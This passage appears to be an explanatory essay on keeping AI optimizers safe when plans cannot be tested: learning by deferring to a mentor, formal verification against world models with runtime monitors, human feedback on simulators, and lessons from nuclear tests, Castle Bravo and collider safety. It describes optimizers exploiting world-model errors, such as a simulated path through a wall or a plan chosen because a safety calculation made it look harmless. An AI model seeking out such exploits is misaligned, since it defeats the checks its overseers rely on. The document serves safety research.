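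Regret here is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe over all rounds minus the learner's. If the mentor's probability is 0.99 and the learner's is 0.95, the regret is 0.04. The goal is for this total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds grows, whereas ordinary guarantees require only the average regret per round to approach zero. The share of rounds in which the learner asks the mentor for help should also approach zero.

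The learner also has to apply the mentor's answers to situations it hasn't asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*: using an answer from a nearby situation adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two. If L is 0.1 and two reactor states are 0.01 apart, using the answer for one in the other adds a risk of at most 0.001.

Even so, the general result is negative. In the worst case, a learner either keeps asking in a substantial share of rounds or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof builds a problem like this one:

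- Each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and the range has 10,000 equal sections.
- In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The other carries a small risk that is highest in the middle of the section and zero at its edges.
- The safe action varies from section to section without any pattern.

With L = 1, a wrong action carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. Over a million rounds, a learner that asks 1,000 questions finds the safe action in at most 1,000 of the 10,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000 and is wrong in about half of them, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

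The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that would be learnable if mistakes were harmless. A finite *Littlestone dimension* is enough to meet this condition. It is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best learner when some policy in the class is always right. A finite *VC dimension* is also enough if no opponent can choose the situations too precisely. It is the size of the largest set of situations in which the class allows every combination of two actions.

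For example, rules of the form "open the valve above a certain pressure" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule opens the valve at a low pressure and closes it at a higher one. An opponent who picks exact pressures can still force mistakes forever by picking pressures closer and closer to the threshold, so the situations need some randomness. The problem with 10,000 unrelated sections has a VC dimension of 10,000, and in the proof this number grows without limit.

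The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight. At random times it asks the mentor what to do, then lowers the weights of policies that would have acted differently from the mentor's answer. In the other rounds, it draws a policy according to the weights. Before acting, it checks whether the mentor has recommended the same action in a sufficiently similar situation, and if not, it asks the mentor. The weights keep wrong actions rare, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be. When a single number describes the situation, a million rounds require about 100,000 questions and add a risk of about 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms.

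This guarantee is only as good as the mentor. If the mentor has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the learner may also have a 20% chance. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no safe mentor exists for it.

The mentor's job is easier because it doesn't require judging the optimizer's plan. Cohen and colleagues, who designed another agent that explores by deferring to a mentor, point out that people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions because it is complex and unfamiliar, even if they wouldn't recognize the danger. An operator who always picks 200 °C protects the plant from a runaway reaction at 240 °C without knowing about it. But the operator would also avoid 240 °C if it were safe, and the model's prediction remains unchecked.

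### Actions that change what comes next

The model above evaluates the learner and the mentor on the same sequence of situations, so it doesn't count the harm when an action leads to worse situations later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes this limitation. It begins with a problem called Heaven or Hell, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing distinguishes the actions in advance, so a learner without help can only guess.

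They compare the total reward of a learner and a mentor who start in the same state and then follow their own paths, with no resets. Under assumptions similar to those of the earlier result, the learner's regret and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

When one number describes the state, each is of order T^(3/4), or about 32,000 over a million rounds. A fall into Hell in the first round would lose almost a million, so if the expected regret is 32,000, the chance of such a fall is at most about 3%. Slowly growing regret is meaningful here because regret counts everything the learner loses after a mistake. A fall near the end would add little to this regret, but the same algorithm has a separate guarantee against catastrophe.

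In the proof, the learner never sees payoffs, so its behavior can't depend on them. Its guarantee against catastrophe therefore holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues choose payoffs that measure how likely an action is to lead away from the states the mentor would reach. A learner that does well on all of these must stay close to the mentor's path, and its lost reward is at most T + 1 times its regret for catastrophe.

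The learner has to ask an impractical number of questions when states are complex. If each state is described by ten numbers, the learner would still ask in about half of the first million rounds, and that share would fall to a tenth only after about 10²² rounds. The learner also has to judge perfectly how similar two states are, which amounts to detecting every unfamiliar situation. World models make confident errors, which suggests that this is hard.

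Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, avoid the need for distances by making the agent pessimistic about anything new. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers it possible to receive −L. Suppose L is 1,000 and familiar actions earn 0.9 per step. The agent will only try a new plan that might earn 1 if it thinks the chance of getting stuck at −1,000 permanently is below about 1 in 10,000. If even its best plan has a predicted value of −1 or less, a mentor takes over until the value recovers. Mentors also take over at random, less often over time, so the agent can learn from strategies it would not have tried.

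The agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor almost all the time. Its own plans also never cause a simple kind of event that no mentor has caused before. An event is simple if a short program could recognize it in the records, such as "the reactor has passed 210 °C". The guarantee therefore doesn't cover dangers that only a long program could recognize.

Under the theorem's schedule, with a discount of 0.9, mentors would still choose about 20% of actions around the millionth step and 3% around the billionth. The theory also assumes the agent is an idealized Bayesian planner, which developers could only approximate.

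### When no mentor knows the answer

An optimizer may propose a plan so far outside human experience that nobody knows what it would do. If there is a safe fallback, the mentor can recommend that, but the effects of the new plan remain unknown.

Liaw and Plaut study a learner that has no mentor and can either carry out an existing policy or abstain. When it abstains, it always earns 0 and learns nothing about what the policy would have earned. The policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy does well in the most familiar situation, and its reward changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar.

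No learner can do well if every situation is far from the familiar one. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, all at a distance of 1,000 from the familiar situation. In one possible world, the policy earns 1 each time it is used. In another, it loses 999 each time. The learner can't tell which world it is in without using the policy. If it never uses the policy, it gives up 1,000 in the good world, and if it uses it even once, it loses 999 in the bad one.

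The learner can do better when situations come independently from a fixed distribution. An algorithm in the same paper acts only in a trusted region around the familiar situation and stops acting wherever its results show that the policy does harm. Its average regret then approaches zero. The trusted region is larger when more rounds lie ahead, because larger losses matter less over a long run. This reasoning doesn't apply to a reactor whose first failure would end the run.

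### Certifying a plan against a world model

If nobody can safely run the plan or say what it would do, a team might try to prove that it is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes this for powerful AI systems. The approach combines a world model, a *safety specification* that defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a *verifier* that proves the system's actions meet the specification in the model or puts an upper bound on the probability that they don't. For the reactor, the specification might set a maximum pressure, and the controller would carry out a plan only after the verifier approved it.

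A full proof covers every outcome the model allows, including ones a few simulated runs would miss. However, it can't correct errors in the model. If the equations leave out the runaway reaction, even a flawless proof will wrongly classify 240 °C as safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the model to include an estimate of its own uncertainty, and give a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a plan proved safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001 and n = 10,000, the bound is again 37%. The error rate ε must also hold for the plan the optimizer picked, not only for old recordings.

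They also rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide. A learned black-box simulator like the G1's ranks just above having no model. Causal models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still.

Because the model may still be wrong, they recommend monitoring the system while it runs. If observations contradict the model, a trusted backup takes over and brings the system to a safe state. Developers can also approve the system for a limited time and require a new proof before it continues. A proof applies only to the model it was based on, so revising the model requires a new proof.

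Monitoring works only if the error becomes visible early enough for the backup to act, and a few seconds' warning may not be enough to cool a reactor. Approving fewer steps at a time helps only if the checks between approvals catch errors. If they catch none, one hundred approvals of 100 steps each, with the same risk per step, still give a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps.

Critics object that proofs apply to symbols, not physical machines. Engineers used formal verification to check the design of a computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their proof covered the computer's logic, not the landing. Critics also doubt that anyone could model people, economies or living cells well enough, or measure their starting conditions. Even with a correct proof, someone would have to confirm that the physical machine matches the one in the proof. Some add that a system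 with a real guarantee would not need monitoring.

Defenders reply that a model can be useful without being precise. It can give a range that is certain to contain the truth, and the verifier can check the plan against everything in that range. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and outsiders can then challenge the assumptions before anyone acts on them.

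They also argue, less convincingly, that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, accurate models of the world must be possible. A planner can reliably reach its goal with a model that ignores side effects, but a safety proof has to cover them. The planner's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network that nobody can audit.

For machines that make DNA to order, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying that the risk from each requested sequence stays below a cautious limit. Critics respond that predicting whether a new virus would harm people could require simulating whole human bodies for years. Defenders answer that it may be enough to show that none of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell. This test would also block some helpful gene therapies, which defenders accept for the sake of caution. But the test is safe only if it covers every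 way a sequence can do harm, and critics point out that someone could also insert a sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

AI systems may make the proofs much easier, as Dalrymple and colleagues expected, and they already produce computer-checked proofs of difficult theorems. But easier proofs don't show whether the model is right about the reactor. Suppose the reaction runs away above 260 °C, and a cautious model predicts that a batch set to 240 °C could peak between 235 °C and 300 °C. The verifier will reject the plan even if the true peak is 242 °C. Before it can approve the plan, someone has to narrow that range with evidence that doesn't come from running the batch.

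## Evidence that can be had without running the plan

A team can learn more about the batch at 240 °C without running it by asking people to judge the model's predictions, testing parts of the plant separately or calculating a worst case. It can also look for similar events in nature or in records of past accidents. Each of these sources can correct only some of the model's errors.

### Asking people which outcome looks real

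RENEW, a method that Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed, uses human judgments of simulated runs instead of real trials. It starts with a model that has already trained on recordings and repeats four steps:

1. Measure the model's epistemic uncertainty in each state by how much an ensemble of three networks disagrees.
2. Draw starting states at random, with uncertain ones more likely, and have the model generate two possible outcomes.
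3. Ask a person which outcome is more physically realistic.
4. Adjust the model so that the chosen outcome becomes more probable relative to the other.

If the model gives the two outcomes probabilities p and q, the method treats this as a prediction that the person will choose the first with probability p/(p + q). Suppose a simulated hand closes on air, and the model gives a probability of 0.6 to the box jumping into the hand and 0.2 to the box staying on the table. This implies a 25% chance that the person will pick the second outcome. If they pick it, training raises the second outcome's probability relative to the first's.

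The question must be about whether a simulated path is realistic, not whether it succeeds. In one of the team's examples, a simulated path through a maze reaches the goal in 3 steps by passing through a wall, while another takes 7 steps and goes around the walls. Someone asked which path is better might choose the shorter one, which would reinforce the exploit.

No people took part in the experiments. A program compared each outcome with the true one and chose the closer match, so every label was synthetic and contained no human mistakes.

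Like a choice used to train a reward model, even a perfect label carries much less information than a real recorded transition. Models that learned from scratch needed about a million labels to match models trained on 1,000 real transitions. Repairing a pretrained model takes far fewer labels, because the model is already right about most transitions. With 1,600 labels, RENEW raised accuracy in a 10 by 10 maze from 87.6% to 97.2%, while the same number of labels spread evenly over the states raised it to 93.2%. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, evenly spread labels made the pretrained model worse, while RENEW improved it.

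The results were weaker for continuous motion. Two predictions drawn from the same narrow bell curve are often almost identical, so comparing them reveals little. When each query compared two outcomes, evenly spread labels led to smaller errors than RENEW's labels in two standard control tasks. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured only prediction error and uncertainty, not whether a newly optimized policy would find fewer exploits.

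People are good at spotting teleporting objects because even infants expect objects to be solid and to continue existing. That intuition doesn't extend to friction that is 10% too low, or to the rate of a chemical reaction. A simulated reactor that peaks at 242 °C looks no more realistic than one that peaks at 300 °C, unless the viewer knows the chemistry. RENEW is also unlikely to show people an error that all three networks share, because it looks for disagreement between them.

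### Testing the parts separately

The United States has maintained its nuclear weapons without explosive tests since 1992. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, describes the experiments that replace them:

- *Hydrodynamic experiments* shock a substitute for plutonium until it flows like a liquid. The substitute can't sustain a chain reaction.
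- *Subcritical experiments* compress real plutonium with high explosives but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction.
- *High-energy-density experiments* use lasers and other machines to reproduce the temperatures and pressures of a nuclear explosion.

Each experiment leaves out something that a full test would include. Only computer simulations connect all the stages, and scientists check those simulations partly against records of old underground tests. That record is unusually large. Countries have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, and the United States set off over half of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech on the treaty that bans nuclear tests. The chemical plant, by contrast, has no record of a full batch at 240 °C.

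Old records also become less relevant as a design or its manufacture changes. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Trump Accelerates New Nuclear Warhead Production* (2026), by a group critical of the programme, argues that newly made plutonium cores could erode confidence in the weapons because nobody can test them in full, or could prompt the United States to resume testing.

No country was openly testing nuclear weapons in October 2026, according to the Arms Control Association, but the moratorium on testing was under strain. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume tests. President Trump has accused Russia and China of testing in secret. Both deny it, and nobody has independently confirmed it. The US budget request for fiscal 2027 has no line for nuclear tests, according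 to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026).

Governments also use partial tests to help them detect foreign nuclear explosions. The NNSA, which maintains US nuclear weapons, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel on September 30 (NNSA, 2026). The data will help it validate models of a nuclear test muffled by a large underground chamber. A chemical blast is a reasonable substitute when the main question is which signals reach the sensors, but it couldn't show whether a warhead works.

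For the reactor, chemists could heat a small flask of the same mixture to 240 °C. But the reaction produces heat throughout the liquid, and the heat escapes through the surface. A vessel 2 metres across has only a twentieth as much surface per litre as a flask of the same shape 10 centimetres across, so the flask could stay at a steady temperature even if the full reactor would overheat uncontrollably. Testing the cooling system separately with hot water wouldn't reveal this either, because water, unlike the mixture, doesn't react faster as it heats up.

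### Calculating a worst case

A *bounding calculation* checks whether a catastrophe could occur if every uncertain quantity had its most dangerous plausible value, rather than predicting what will happen.

A famous example concerns the fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere by making nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse in a chain reaction. The physicist Hans Bethe recalled in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* that Edward Teller's early calculations contained unjustified assumptions. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin then analyzed the problem more carefully and set out their analysis in a 1946 report.

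The three physicists compared the energy that fusion would add to the hot air with the energy that its electrons would radiate away. Air is so transparent to this radiation that the energy would escape instead of heating the surrounding gas. If the losses exceed the gains at every temperature, the reaction dies out. To exaggerate the gains, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei react very readily and deposit all the energy where they react. They also looked for other fuels, such as the hydrogen in steam that a blast might raise from the ocean.

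According to the report's summary, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the losses still exceeded the gains, and only bombs much larger than those then under consideration could reach the necessary temperatures. Even with such bombs, collisions between electrons and light would drain off more energy. But the margin shrank at the highest temperatures, and the physicists recommended further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The report stayed classified until 1973, so outsiders couldn't check it.

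A similar calculation might be enough to show that the reactor is safe. Suppose the mixture can release at most 120 kilojoules per kilogram, and it takes 2 kilojoules to warm a kilogram by 1 °C. If everything reacted at once and the cooling failed, the temperature would rise by 60 °C, from 240 °C to 300 °C. If the vessel can withstand 350 °C and the pressure that comes with it, the batch is safe however fast the reaction goes.

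This bound covers interactions between the parts, because no combination of faults can release energy that the mixture doesn't contain. But it includes only the reactions the chemists know about. If the mixture also decomposes above 280 °C and releases another 300 kilojoules per kilogram, the temperature could reach 450 °C.

### The reaction missing from Castle Bravo

An omission of this kind led the designers of a US hydrogen bomb to predict less than half its actual yield. The bomb, tested at Bikini on March 1, 1954, as Castle Bravo, produced 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6 to 7, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Other accounts put the prediction as low as 4 megatons or as high as 8.

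Only 40% of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, as Brookings' *Castle Bravo* notes, and most of the rest was lithium-7. The designers assumed that only the lithium-6 would react, according to the nuclear history blog Restricted Data. But neutrons from the explosion also split lithium-7 into helium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses very energetically. The National Interest's *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People* calls this a "tritium bonus".

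Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated nearby islanders, US servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The designers were experts who knew that the stakes were high, but they wrongly believed that lithium-7 wouldn't react. An experiment that fired fast neutrons at lithium-7 could have exposed the mistake, but they had no reason to run one while they held that belief. More precise measurements of lithium-6 or a more accurate solution of their equations wouldn't have exposed it.

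The 1946 report followed the rule of assuming the worst wherever there is doubt. Applying that rule to the lithium would have meant counting all of it as fuel, but people can apply the rule only where they have doubts.

### Events that nature has already produced

Experiments that occur in nature include every reaction, even those no one has thought of. Physicists relied on this when they assessed the safety of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle accelerator near New York. One fear was that its collisions might create a *strangelet*, a clump of hypothetical matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of that matter.

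*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the *cosmic-ray argument* against the fear that a particle collider could cause a catastrophe. Fast particles from space have always struck the Moon and the stars, many with far more energy than any collider can produce. The Moon and the stars are still there, so such collisions are presumably harmless.

The argument works only if the natural collisions resemble the artificial ones closely enough. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the debris keeps moving at high speed and may pass through without interacting. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so the debris can be much slower and has more time to interact. Physicists therefore looked at collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets from those collisions, and newly forming stars would absorb them. Dangerous strangelets would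 destroy the stars, so the observed rate of stellar explosions limits how common they can be. From this limit, the physicists calculated a risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found another gap in the argument that had been used to justify running the collider for the previous five years. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to ask the question. The same mistake is easy to make with chemical plants. Suppose 20 plants tried running at 240 °C and 5 exploded. A survey of the plants still operating would find 15 that run at 240 °C and no explosions. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the missing observers using a model of when planets form, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

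### When the safety argument may be wrong

The corrected risk turned out to be lower than the original estimate, but the episode shows that experts can miss a flaw in an important safety argument. Ord and colleagues point out that a calculated risk applies only if the argument behind it is sound. The full risk has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed).

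Suppose a safety report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. There is a one in a thousand chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The risk from a flawed argument is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. This is a thousand times the figure in the report, so nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility of a flaw.

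Making the report's figure smaller wouldn't help. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster involving black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. Even with a figure that low, the same two chances of one in a thousand would still make the total one in a million.

Serious flaws are probably not that rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got the same scrutiny as papers in top journals. The analysis of strangelets had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%, more than a million times the risk that the analysis reported.

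Even if the argument contains an error, the catastrophe may not happen, and the probability that it will is the hardest number to estimate. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues suppose that a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people and that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. If the chance of a flaw is one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. They consider it too bold to assume such a low figure without further argument. A physicist could reply that most flawed safety arguments still reach the right conclusion, as the one about strangelets apparently did.

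That reply is much weaker for a plan from an optimizer. An optimizer may pick a plan because a safety calculation made it look harmless, whereas nobody chose the collider's energy for that reason.

Critics object that this reasoning could be used to forbid anything, even dropping a pencil, since no argument for safety is certain. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it and not dropping it seem equally likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. They also apply the reasoning to their own method. If there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the combined estimate is still about one in 10 million.

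The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. Mangano and Steven Giddings gave three arguments that black holes made at the LHC wouldn't be dangerous. Several theories predict that any such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would then already have left dangerous ones stuck inside the Earth or other bodies. If they were stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or already have consumed dense stars that astronomers can still see. As with simulators, three arguments give much more protection than one only if they don't share a flaw.

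### Accidents and near misses

Some situations are too dangerous to stage but have already happened by accident. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention a Cruise robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and kept driving, dragging the person. After such an accident, developers can reproduce the situation in a simulator and then with a dummy under a real car. The accident also involved the sensors, software and vehicle working together, unlike separate tests of each.

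The team can use smaller incidents to test a model's estimate of larger ones. Suppose the reactor's model predicts that the temperature will overshoot by more than 10 °C in one batch in 5,000. The plant's records cover 5,000 batches at 200 °C and contain eight such overshoots. If the model were right, the chance of eight or more would be about one in 100,000. The team should therefore distrust the model's predictions about rarer and larger overshoots, even though no batch has ever exploded.

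A perfect match between the records and the model would be less informative. It would confirm the model's predictions near 200 °C but not at 240 °C, where another reaction might begin. Designers learned from Castle Bravo to count lithium-7, but the test could not reveal which other reactions they had overlooked.

### Failures between the parts

NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because a contractor's software gave its output in imperial units and the program that used that output was written for metric ones. Each program could have passed its own tests, because the fault was the mismatch between them.

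The number of possible mismatches grows quickly with the number of parts. A system with 10 parts has 45 pairs. If tests have shown that every part works by itself, but each pair has an independent 1% chance of a hidden mismatch, the chance of at least one mismatch is 36%. Some failures also involve three or more parts.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Interactions between parts |
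|---|---|---|---|
| People's comparisons | Objects that teleport, vanish or pass through walls | Wrong rates, forces and temperatures | Only if the result looks impossible |
| Component tests | Faults in a part under the tested conditions | Effects of scale, and processes that nobody thought to test | Only if the team tests the parts together |
| Bounding calculations | Whether known processes could cause a catastrophe in the worst case | Processes missing from the calculation | Covered if the limit applies to the whole system |
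| Natural events | The effects of unknown processes as well as known ones | Differences between the event and the plan, and cases that left no survivors | Covered if the same interactions occur in nature |
| Accidents and near misses | Failures of the whole system in real use | Failures without a precedent | Covered for the equipment and conditions involved |

For the reactor, the limit on total energy seems the most useful evidence, because it holds however the parts interact. Its main weakness is that it may leave out a reaction, which a component test can look for. Chemists could seal a few grams of the mixture in a strong glass container, heat it slowly to 350 °C and measure whether it gives off more heat than they expected. If it decomposes at 280 °C, they find out without risking the plant. If nothing unusual happens, the mixture may still behave differently in the reactor, because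 the metal of the vessel might speed up a reaction that glass doesn't. They should repeat the test with a piece of that metal in the container.
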